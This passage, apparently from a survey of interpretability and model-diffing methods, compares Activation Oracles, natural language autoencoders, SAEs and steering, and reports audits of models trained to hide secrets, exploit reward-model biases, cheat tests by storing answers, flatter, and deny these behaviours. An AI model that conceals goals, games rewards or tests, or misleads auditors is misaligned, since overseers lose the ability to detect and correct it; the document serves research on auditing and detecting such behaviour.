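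In three experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter student, no latent that had been active at least ten times in 3 million tokens disappeared after training, and no comparable latent appeared. More than 98% of the frequently used latents stayed within 20% of their original activation frequency. On a given token, however, about one in ten of the active latents differed after training. With one teacher, the student's latent for "Wait" became active 35% less often, close to the 34% reduction in the teacher.

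Yu and colleagues conclude that this kind of training reweights existing features. Their evidence is stronger than evidence from a fixed base SAE, because their dictionary could have learned new features from the trained student. But BatchTopK tends to produce shared latents, which could hide rare new features, and the result may not apply to other training methods. Yu and colleagues cite Shi and colleagues (2026), who found that fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions did introduce new features.

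The researchers also tested whether reweighting features affects performance. Fine-tuning the student on the teacher's own answers beforehand raised its final average accuracy on three sets of competition problems from 17.6% to 22.0%, again without adding features. When they imposed the same pattern of reweighting on a student that hadn't received this preparation, without changing its weights, its accuracy came close to that of the prepared student. Applying the same changes to shuffled features did not have this effect.

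## Encoders that describe activations in words

Crosscoders and difference SAEs produce numbered latents that somebody still has to interpret. A verbaliser skips this step by turning activations directly into text. Pan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations, a task they named LatentQA. Their training examples were conversations in which an assistant had instructions to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate. The verbaliser received activations from the conversation and learned to answer questions such as what tone the assistant used. The researchers could supply correct answers because they had the instructions.

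### How an Activation Oracle works

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried to train a more general verbaliser that could handle questions very different from its training examples. An Activation Oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains the number of the layer the activations came from, one placeholder token per activation, and a question, such as whether the text is positive. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each activation vᵢ to the oracle's own activation hᵢ at the matching placeholder:

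hᵢ′ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ vᵢ/‖vᵢ‖.

This is ordinary steering, with the added vector rescaled to the length of the oracle's own activation. The oracle's remaining layers process the result as they would any other token's activation. Pan and colleagues replaced the placeholder's activation instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacing it, the activations at the placeholders grew by a factor of up to 100,000 during training.

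They trained each oracle on about a million examples of three tasks.

| Task | Examples | What the oracle learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about instructions | 64,000 | Descriptions of how an assistant behaves, using Pan and colleagues' data |
| Classification | 336,000 | Yes or no, for example to whether a statement is true |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | The text just before or after the tokens the activations came from |

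Context prediction needs no labels, so researchers can create examples from any text. Adding tasks generally helped, with ten of 12 combinations of model and test having their best result with all three tasks. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took about 10 hours on one H100, less than Minder and colleagues needed for a crosscoder on the much smaller Gemma 2 2B.

### Four auditing tasks

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles only on activations from the original models, then tested them on fine-tuned versions in four tasks. In the Taboo task, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B each give hints about a secret word without saying it. In the gender task, a model answers as though the user were a man or a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. In the hidden-instruction task, Llama 3.3 70B follows an instruction written in base64 and refuses to reveal it. The last task uses six models trained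 to give bad financial, medical or sporting advice.

For the three tasks with secrets, the researchers asked the fine-tuned model for its secret, and it didn't reveal it. They then passed the model's activations to the oracle with a question such as "What is the secret word in this text?"

| Task | Activation Oracle | Best earlier interpretability method |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 21% | 4% |
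| User's gender | 97% | Lower, using an SAE |
| Hidden instruction | 59% | 52% |
| Bad advice | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5, using the activation difference lens |

The oracle matched or beat every other method on three of the four tasks. Anthropic notes in a summary of the research that the exception was the hidden instruction, which prompting techniques could get the model to reveal without access to activations.

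These results are impressive for a tool that had never been trained on a fine-tuned model's activations, although it still missed the secret word about four times out of five. General chat made up 90% of the training data for the Taboo and gender models and half of it for the bad-advice models, so the results also don't depend on the undiluted training data that made Minder and colleagues' model organisms so easy to interpret.

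### Asking about a difference

For the bad-advice models, Karvonen and colleagues used Minder and colleagues' barista-joke prompt. At each of its first ten tokens, they subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and gave the oracle the difference, so its answer should mainly reflect the fine-tuning rather than the prompt. They asked the oracle to describe what was happening in the text, sampled ten answers and gave them to Minder and colleagues' GPT-5 agent in place of the lens's output.

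A grade of 2 meant that the agent had identified the topic of the training, such as finance. Higher grades required noticing that something was wrong with the model, but only one of the six models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions at a significant rate (18%). The oracle and the lens may therefore have tied because most of the models left little room for a higher grade. The oracle was more practical because it worked with one fixed question, whereas the lens needed its steering strength tuned for each model.

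The rescaling step is a particular problem for differences. The formula divides vᵢ by its length, so the oracle receives the same input for a large difference as for one a hundredth of the size in the same direction. If fine-tuning barely changed an activation, the oracle may therefore describe a difference that is mostly noise. A team should measure the length of the difference separately.

### The verbaliser and the reconstructor

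Activation Oracles need training questions with known answers, which limits what they can learn. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for such questions by training a verbaliser to reconstruct activations, as an SAE does, but with text as the intermediate representation.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of one token's input vector and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor R reads only the description. It keeps just the layers up to the one h came from, and a learned linear map with an offset turns its final activation into an estimate of h. Training reduces the loss

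L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖².

The reconstructor can learn by ordinary gradient-based training, with descriptions as inputs and activations as targets. Because the verbaliser chooses discrete words, and the error doesn't change smoothly from one word to another, it learns by reinforcement learning instead, with −‖h − R(z)‖² as the reward. In the open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. For example, if three descriptions give errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the last becomes more likely and the first less likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale all activations to length 1 before computing errors, so the descriptions only need to capture an activation's direction, not its size.

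The loss doesn't require descriptions that people can understand. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. So the researchers first fine-tuned both models on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each activation. After this step alone, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised that to between 60% and 80%. A further penalty helped keep the text readable.

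The method takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100s, or 576 GPU-hours. The method also generates hundreds of tokens to describe each activation, so using it on every token of a long conversation is impractical.

### Sentences and sparse codes

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts natural language autoencoders with SAEs, whose learned dictionaries researchers have to label after training. A natural language autoencoder uses ordinary English from the start, so it can combine ideas in ways that no single SAE latent represents.

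Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this useful when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The descriptions repeatedly suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, well before it wrote any Russian and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected faulty fine-tuning data and later found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. With an Activation Oracle, they would have had to think of the right question in advance, which would have been hard.

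Text is worse than a sparse code for measuring changes. If a latent's average value rises from 1.1 to 3.2 after fine-tuning, a team can plot the increase and compare it with changes in other latents. Two text descriptions that both mention flattery don't provide such a number. A sparse code also covers the whole activation in principle, apart from reconstruction error, whereas an Activation Oracle covers only what someone asks about.

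Verbalisers can also add inferences that the model under study never made. Anthropic gives the example of a model whose activations represent several facts about a user, but not the inference that the user is Irish. A verbaliser could make that inference from the facts, and a reader would wrongly attribute it to the model. An SAE is less likely to add such inferences because its encoder is only a linear map followed by a threshold.

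Accurate reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to estimate the activation, but the description may still be false. The reconstructor is a language model and can get that information from a false statement. For example, the verbaliser wrongly claimed that a passage about Korean historical records referred to a particular chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. The claim still points the reconstructor to Korean history, so training may reward it.

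Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting individual claims from descriptions. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but relevant claims harmed it more than deleting unrelated ones. These differences were too noisy to identify which claims in a given description were false. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even though the reconstruction improved.

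Most of the information in the descriptions seems to be in their ordinary meaning, although the two models could in theory pass information through a hidden code in the wording. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

### How much the descriptions reveal

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated the descriptions with five tests in which they could predict what the activations should contain. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the Opus 4.6 verbaliser improved from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests don't show that the activations are necessary.

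*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more demanding comparison. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B to identify hidden attributes of texts, using either the text itself or descriptions of four to eight activations from it. In one test, the texts were English essays and the attribute was which of nine native languages the writer spoke. Across the tests, Qwen3-8B was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways of asking. The descriptions can therefore reveal information that is in the model's activations but not in its answers to direct questions.

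Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training included documents about a fictional study of 52 biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An investigating agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew its odd habits exploited reward-model biases.

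In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents given the descriptions won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without the descriptions won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. An SAE trained on the same general text revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive behind them. The descriptions didn't help agents find significantly more habits, so they helped mainly by connecting the habits to a common cause. The result also depended on the layer. Descriptions from just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases.

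In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied the method to differences between models. They first checked that the verbaliser could handle subtraction, using word analogies such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". Descriptions of the combined activation named the right word in 80% to 87% of cases and almost never mentioned the subtracted one. When they gave the verbaliser the difference in activations between a Taboo model and its original, the descriptions named the secret word for most of the models.

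The best tokens for this came before the user's prompt, in the fixed text that introduces the conversation. Activations there don't depend on what the user asks, so a team can look for a change without generating an answer or guessing which prompt will trigger the change.

The method did less well on three models trained to give bad advice. On Minder and colleagues' grading scale, it averaged 2.67 out of 5, compared with 3.55 for the activation difference lens, 3.18 for an Activation Oracle and 1.80 for an agent that could only question the models. The descriptions often began with the style of the text, such as a blog article, and the agent reading them mistook this for the main finding.

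Extra training on differences helped more for Qwen2.5 7B than for Gemma 3 12B. Blasi Núñez and colleagues added a reward for naming the secret word and tested the verbaliser on Taboo models it hadn't trained on. The share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma.

### Describing a change in the weights

A verbaliser that reads activations will miss a change that doesn't affect the chosen text. Goel and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this by having the fine-tuned model describe its own weight change. If fine-tuning changes the original weights W by ΔW, they add an adapter A, which is another set of weight changes, to get

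W + ΔW + A.

Researchers train a single adapter on many fine-tuned models whose changes they already know, so that each model correctly answers a question about its training. They then add the same adapter to a new fine-tuned model. However, the adapter generalises weakly from one kind of behaviour to another. For example, an adapter trained on models with hidden triggers may not help with a model that has learned to flatter its users. A team would therefore need a rough idea of the change before choosing the adapter's training examples, which makes the method less useful for discovering unknown changes.

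### Invention and guessing from context

Verbalisers often give wrong answers with no sign of doubt. Karvonen and colleagues note that their oracles were not trained to express uncertainty, so the oracles usually answer even when they have little information. In 2026, researchers testing the oracles on safety-related tasks asked them to predict the answers to arithmetic problems from the model's activations. The oracles gave the same few numbers, including 10 and 12, for every problem, even when the correct answer was 138 or −8,369. In another test, about half of the oracle's answers were too vague or generic to be of much use.

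A correct answer may also come from the surrounding text. An activation contains much information about nearby words, and context prediction trains the oracle to recover them. If the words "modular arithmetic" appear just before the chosen token and the oracle's output is that the model is unsure about modular arithmetic, the oracle may have recovered the phrase and guessed that the model is unsure.

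Ruling this out requires a test in which the text doesn't contain the information. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, then gave them only a prompt such as "My name is Maria Silva". The oracles identified details such as her favourite food about 14% of the time in the open models, compared with about 5% for a copy without oracle training, and 35% of the time in Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles recovered far from all of what fine-tuning had added, since the fine-tuned open models themselves answered such questions correctly more than 80% of the time. This comparison may understate the oracles' performance, because the models' own accuracy fell to near chance on yes-or-no questions, which suggests that the activations don't represent these facts very robustly.

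Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether the oracles can detect information that isn't visible in the text. Researchers testing the oracles on safety-related tasks found 54 short passages that a model had written both when a problem gave all the necessary information and when it didn't. For 53 of them, the oracle gave the same answer about the activations from both situations. But when the researchers steered a model weakly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the text.

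An oracle's answer can also depend on how the question is worded and which token's activations it reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording changed scores by up to 10%. In Karvonen and colleagues' Taboo task, an oracle trained only on questions about instructions found 4.4% of the secret words when given activations from the whole prompt, but 21.6% when given only those from the token that opens the assistant's reply. A team investigating an unknown change has no correct answers to help it choose the best token. Research in 2026 found that oracles fine-tuned on models that conceal a concept can fail to report that concept.

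### Checks on a verbaliser's claims

To check a verbaliser's answer, a team should first repeat the question without activations, then give the same text to an ordinary copy of the model. If either produces the same answer, the verbaliser's answer isn't evidence about the activation. These checks matter most for topics the verbaliser already knows about. When researchers asked about subjects that Chinese models censor, an ordinary copy that read only the text often did about as well as the verbaliser.

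For a fine-tuned model, the team should also run the verbaliser on other fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that "book" and "song" appeared in descriptions of every Taboo model, whatever its secret word. Without that comparison, the verbaliser would have seemed to identify the secret word in the "book" and "song" models.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the text were more likely to be true if they recurred in descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and that broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations. They could check these claims against the text, but claims about a model's reasoning are harder to check and may have a different error rate.

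It also helps to get a description before asking about a suspected trait, because a question about flattery makes an answer about flattery more likely. Natural language autoencoders work without a question, and so does the verbaliser in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which is designed to reduce invented content. With an Activation Oracle, the team can start with an open question, then try several wordings of a more specific one.

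A verbaliser trained on the original model may not work well on the fine-tuned one. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that natural language autoencoders usually reconstructed activations from lightly fine-tuned models about as well as those from the original models, although Llama 3.3 70B was an exception. The autoencoder for Qwen2.5 7B became unusable on a version of the model that had been further trained extensively on code. The researchers recommend measuring how far fine-tuning has moved the activations before reusing a verbaliser. A team using a natural language autoencoder can also measure its reconstruction error directly.

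Steering gives a stronger test of whether a description captures something that affects behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description of an activation from a poem that Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited it to refer to a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted the results:

v = R(edited description) − R(original description).

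Adding a rescaled version of the vector v to the original activation made the model end the line with "mouse" or a related rhyme about half the time. Another experiment changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers. Steering with the resulting vector made the model choose odd numbers more often than a random vector did. The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the desired output, so the vector probably changed how the model represented the reward rather than promoting a word from the description.

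## Comparisons of directions, dictionaries and verbalisers

Steering can show that a verbaliser's description was right, but researchers have to test several tools on the same task to learn whether one that uses less compute would have given the same answer. The best tool for detection is often not the best for control or discovery.

### Detecting a named concept

Wu and colleagues ran *AXBENCH* on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers of each. For each layer, they tested 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept came with an SAE latent that supposedly represented it. Most of the other methods learned each concept from 144 examples, which cost less than a cent to generate.

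The test passages included difficult negatives that use a related word in another sense, so a negative for river banks might mention a savings bank. The score is the AUROC, which is the chance that a method rates a random passage with the concept above a random passage without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Source of its score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
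| Difference in means | Average positive activation minus average negative one | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | Classifier trained on the two sets of activations | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1 | One vector trained to detect and steer together | 0.938 |
| Prompting | Language model that reads the passage and rates it | 0.929 |
| SAE, latent chosen by examples | Latent that best separates the training examples | 0.917 |
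| Bag of words | Classifier trained on word counts | 0.914 |
| Supervised steering vector | Vector trained to make the positive responses likelier | 0.912 |
| Linear artificial tomography | Main direction of the differences between random pairs of activations | 0.712 |
| SAE, latent chosen by label | Latent whose published label gave the concept | 0.695 |
| Principal component analysis | Direction of highest variance in the positive activations | 0.652 |
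| Integrated gradients | Gradients of a trained classifier | 0.426 |
| Input × gradients | Gradients of a trained classifier | 0.246 |

Both SAE rows use the same dictionaries. Choosing the latent by its performance on labelled examples, instead of by its automatic label, raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the SAE's deficit came from poor labels. Wu and colleagues note that the automatic labels tend to describe particular tokens and miss abstract properties. But a team with enough labelled examples to choose a latent can also use them to compute a difference in means, which scored slightly higher.

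The bag-of-words method uses no activations, yet it scored within 0.03 of the best method, which makes all the high scores less impressive. Wu and colleagues say the bag-of-words method exploits statistical quirks of text written by language models. The test may also be too easy to show differences between the best methods.

SAEs still did poorly when the concept was rare, although one might expect a sparse code to do better there. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative passages, so that only about 1% of passages contained the concept, and the ranking barely changed.

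A single latent may be an unfair test of a whole dictionary. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on many latents at once. They chose conditions where a sparse code might help, such as few examples, noisy labels or test data unlike the training data. The SAE probes beat ordinary probes on some datasets but had no consistent advantage. The same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that its ordinary probes for harmful intent worked better than its SAE probes on unfamiliar prompts.

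### Steering towards a named concept

Wu and colleagues scored steering by the harmonic mean of three ratings from 0 to 2, as described earlier. The last column below shows how often each method beat the SAE on the same concept, counting ties as half a win.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average | Wins against SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
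| LoReFT (low-rank changes to activations) | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – | 0.676 | 88.8% |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE, latent chosen by label | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 | 50.0% |
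| SAE, latent chosen by examples | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 45.8% |
| Principal component analysis | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 | 0.105 | 43.1% |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.026 | 34.3% |

Prompting and difference in means steered better than the SAE, but four other ways of finding a direction steered worse, including the linear probe, which was almost the best detector. The claim in the paper's full title that even simple baselines outperform SAEs is therefore true of only some baselines. Difference in means also beat the SAE by less in the later layers. At layer 31 of the larger model, it did better on only 52.2% of concepts.

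Neither method steered well in absolute terms. Every nonzero score is at least 1, so difference in means, which averaged 0.239, scored zero on at least three-quarters of its responses. The SAE scored zero on at least 83%.

Choosing latents by examples greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. The latent that detected months but promoted years was also better suited to detection than to steering.

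Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 tries to avoid this mismatch by training one vector w to both detect and control a concept. Each token with activation h gets a detection value, ReLU(h·w). The method averages the k highest values in the text, multiplies w by this average, and adds the result to every activation. Training makes the positive responses more likely under this intervention and penalises detection values outside the top k. With the same 144 examples, ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as difference in means. A weak difference-in-means result is therefore poor evidence that no single direction can control a concept.

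Prompting easily outperformed the other methods, especially on the larger model. But it doesn't help a team understand how fine-tuning changed a model. For example, almost any chat model will flatter its user if told to, which doesn't explain how fine-tuning made a model flatter people without being told.

### Choosing the latents first

Jørgensen and Hansen replied that *AXBENCH* had underrated SAEs by relying on bad labels. They replaced these with the Stack Exchange tags described earlier, taken from 11 forums, and used SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. Their score for how well a latent matches a tag is

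F1 = 2TP / (2TP + cFP + FN),

where TP, FP and FN count the true positives, false positives and false negatives. The weight c adjusts for how common the tag is, so that every tag gets the score it would have if one post in 1,000 carried it. For a tag on 1% of posts, a false positive counts about ten times as much as a false negative. The researchers ignored tags with few posts and kept the 50 best of the remaining pairs of latent and tag.

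Steering with these latents gave scores for several forums that were about level with LoRA's in *AXBENCH* and at least three times the SAE's original score on the 9B model. Prompting still scored higher. Some of the successes were odd. When asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model steered with an alcohol latent correctly answered "Bonsoir", then added a reminder to drink responsibly, and the response scored 1.5 out of 2.

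Wu and colleagues chose the concepts first and then tested how well each method steered towards them, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen started with a dictionary of about 131,000 latents and searched for the ones that best matched a tag. Even if only 1% of those latents steered well, there would be about 1,300 good ones to find. But a team that wants to control flattery might find that none of them represents it.

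The comparison with LoRA has a related problem, because LoRA's scores come from the original *AXBENCH* concepts rather than the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting also improved on the tags, probably because words such as "baseball" are clearer than many automatic labels, so LoRA might have improved too. Running LoRA and difference in means on the same 50 tags would have been a fairer test.

Tuning the strength separately for each latent probably explains less of the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen say that *AXBENCH* used one strength for all concepts, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing the best strength for each concept. The reply did use more instructions to choose the strength, 20 per latent instead of ten.

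Selection still mattered, because latents chosen by the new procedure steered better than random ones even when both kept their old labels. The improvement also held at a layer the researchers had not used for tuning. The chosen latents nearly matched prompting at making the concept appear in the text, so most of their remaining deficit was in fluency and in following instructions. The researchers describe steering as controlled damage to the model. They could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the same procedure, so the result may depend on the model or its SAEs.

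### Mathematics and formatting

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, compared SAE and activation-difference directions on tasks with objective answers. To find vectors that would steer base versions of Gemma 2 to reason step by step, Xie ran each maths problem with and without eight worked examples in the prompt. Xie averaged the differences in activation to get one steering vector. For the other, Xie listed the SAE latents most active at the last token of each prompt, removed those that also appeared without the worked examples, and took the vector from one of the remaining latents.

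Adding the latent's decoder vector at a constant strength could make the model repeat "Since" endlessly. Xie therefore reduced the strength α with each generated token t:

αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ.

With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the strength is 400 for the first token, about 119 for the second and only 3 by the ninth, so the latent mainly affects how the answer begins. The table gives the percentage of problems in which the correct answer appeared anywhere in the response.

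| Model and test | No steering | Difference in means | SAE latent | One added word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, GSM8K | 5.76 | 13.04 | 18.88 | 18.43 |
| 2B, ASDiv | 49.23 | 50.25 | 55.98 | 56.25 |
| 2B, MAWPS | 56.37 | 58.16 | 69.49 | 69.69 |
| 2B, SVAMP | 39.70 | 42.20 | 43.50 | 44.20 |
| 9B, GSM8K | 22.37 | 58.68 | 52.16 | 51.55 |
| 9B, ASDiv | 73.13 | 74.71 | 76.93 | 76.79 |
| 9B, MAWPS | 80.82 | 82.90 | 85.47 | 85.43 |
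| 9B, SVAMP | 64.70 | 56.00 | 70.80 | 68.30 |

The SAE latent did better than difference in means in seven of the eight tests. But adding one word to the prompt ("Since" for the smaller model, "to" for the larger one) worked about as well as the latent. Difference in means also seemed to work through an opening word. It made the 9B model start with "First", and adding that word by hand gave 58.15% on GSM8K, almost the same as steering. The experiment may therefore have compared the effects of different opening words more than two representations of reasoning. Xie also appears to have used whichever value of k worked best on each test, which would favour the SAE.

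Formatting results were mixed on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Difference in means produced valid JSON in 97.56% of cases, compared with 43.90% for the best latent. It also did slightly better on lowercase text (95.56% to 92.22%), but the best latent did better on uppercase text (81.61% to 65.52%). The label of that uppercase latent concerns rules and conditions in user agreements, so a search of the labels for mentions of capital letters would not have found it.

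### Auditing models with hidden behaviours

All these experiments began with a known target. To test discovery, researchers have to hide the target from the investigator. Marks and colleagues did this with human teams in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025. They trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using methods that included SAEs, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and searches of the training data. SAEs can therefore contribute to a real investigation, but it's hard to say how much they contributed here because the teams used several methods. The exercise also can't be repeated with the same people, because they now know the answer.

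In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, so they could run the same audit many times with different tools. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation, or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from 40,000 documents that described it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, either by showing it only acceptable replies or by using a method called KTO, which also penalised confessions. The 14 behaviours, two sources and two methods give 56 models.

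The agent always had ordinary chat access, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After its investigation it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. Each combination of tool and model had 16 runs.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with many generated inputs | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated inputs | 53.2% |
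| Prefilling the model's reply, with many generated inputs | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, with inputs written by the agent | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The most successful tools didn't use activations. In text completion, for example, the model continues raw text without the usual chat format, and may reproduce what it learned in training. A second language model wrote up to 100 inputs at a time for this tool. When the agent had to write its own inputs, it did not use text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

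The tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and then on acceptable replies, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on the KTO models. Activation Oracles and a steering vector based on prefilled confessions worked best, each beating chat access alone on eight of the 14 behaviours. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

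In one case, the agent discovered a model's opposition to AI regulation in only one run out of 16 with chat alone. With the SAE it succeeded in eight, because latents for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with the Activation Oracle, and two of the tools without access to activations led to 15 successes each.

More often, the agent failed to use the evidence it had. One model cheated by writing programs that stored the expected answers to tests. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which should have been a strong hint, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A more capable investigator might get more from the same latents.

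The SAE tool also had no access to the model before fine-tuning. It listed the 50 most active latents at each token of 50 fixed prompts, then filtered out the incoherent lists. A latent that is always active on such prompts could appear in a list even if fine-tuning had not affected it. Subtracting the original model's average latent activations would have removed it, as in the search that led to the toxic persona latent. *AuditBench* is therefore better evidence about SAEs used on one model than about SAEs used to compare two.

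Fixed prompts can also miss a behaviour that needs a particular trigger. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the activation-based tools helped find this behaviour. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, some of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed that lead and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it.

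### A better honesty vector

Honesty steering was the worst tool in *AuditBench*, partly because steered models often produced false confessions, which the agent then pursued. But *AuditBench* derived the steering vector from only the last-token activations of a single pair of transcripts. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tried to build a better vector in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*.

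The researchers used 50 scenarios in which the model had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asked about it. The model answered each question twice, once instructed to report truthfully and once instructed to deflect. The researchers averaged the activations over each answer and trained a linear classifier to separate the honest answers from the dishonest ones. The classifier's direction was very close to the difference between the mean activations of the two groups.

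They also changed how the vector acts. Let v̂ be the honesty direction with length 1, and ρ = h·v̂ the activation's value along it. If ρ is below the classifier's threshold m, one method sets it to a fixed target value. The other method moves the activation across the threshold by an amount that depends on how far below it lies:

h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂.

For example, with α = 1, m = 1 and ρ = −2, the new value is 4, which is as far above the threshold as the old value was below it. Both methods leave activations above the threshold unchanged.

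Herbster and colleagues gave the investigator these tools to use on the two groups of *AuditBench* models trained on documents. The investigator found 83% to 91% of the hidden behaviours, compared with 35% to 39% with the original honesty tool and 42% to 44% without steering. The vector worked on the fine-tuned models even though it came from the original Llama model.

The researchers credit both the new examples and the new steering methods, but they didn't test them separately on these models. Results on another benchmark, MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, suggest that the vector matters more than the steering method. The original Llama scored 53.6% without steering and 77.1% with the new vector added at a constant strength, while the two selective methods scored 75.5% and 81.2%. This is encouraging for simple steering, although constant addition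 damaged the model's general abilities more than the second selective method did.

Text completion with many generated inputs had already reached success rates of 86.6% and 82.6% on the same two groups in *AuditBench*, without access to activations. Models trained on documents also confessed more readily than the others, so they may suit honesty steering especially well. Herbster and colleagues report no results for the models trained on conversations. The baselines also differ between the papers, since Sheshadri and colleagues' figures imply a success rate of about 29% for the original honesty tool on one of the groups. The experiment still establishes that a direction can fail in one study because of how the researchers built it.

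### Comparing what two models write

In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) asked whether an SAE is useful for finding differences between models when a team can see only the models' answers. They collected two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts and compared two ways of finding patterns in those answers.

In the first method, a language model described the differences between each pair of answers, and the researchers grouped similar descriptions and summarised each group. In the second, a separate reader model processed all the answers, and the researchers used an SAE on its activations to find latents that were active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. A language model then described those latents. The SAE therefore represented the reader model's activations on the text and contained no information about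 the activations of the two models being compared.

A judge checked each description on 500 new prompts, deciding whether it applied more to one model's answer than to the other's. Frequency was the share of prompts where the description applied to either answer, and accuracy was the share of those prompts where it applied to the right model's answer. Separating the two measures avoids undervaluing rare behaviour. In a version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained on risky financial advice, the description of harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%.

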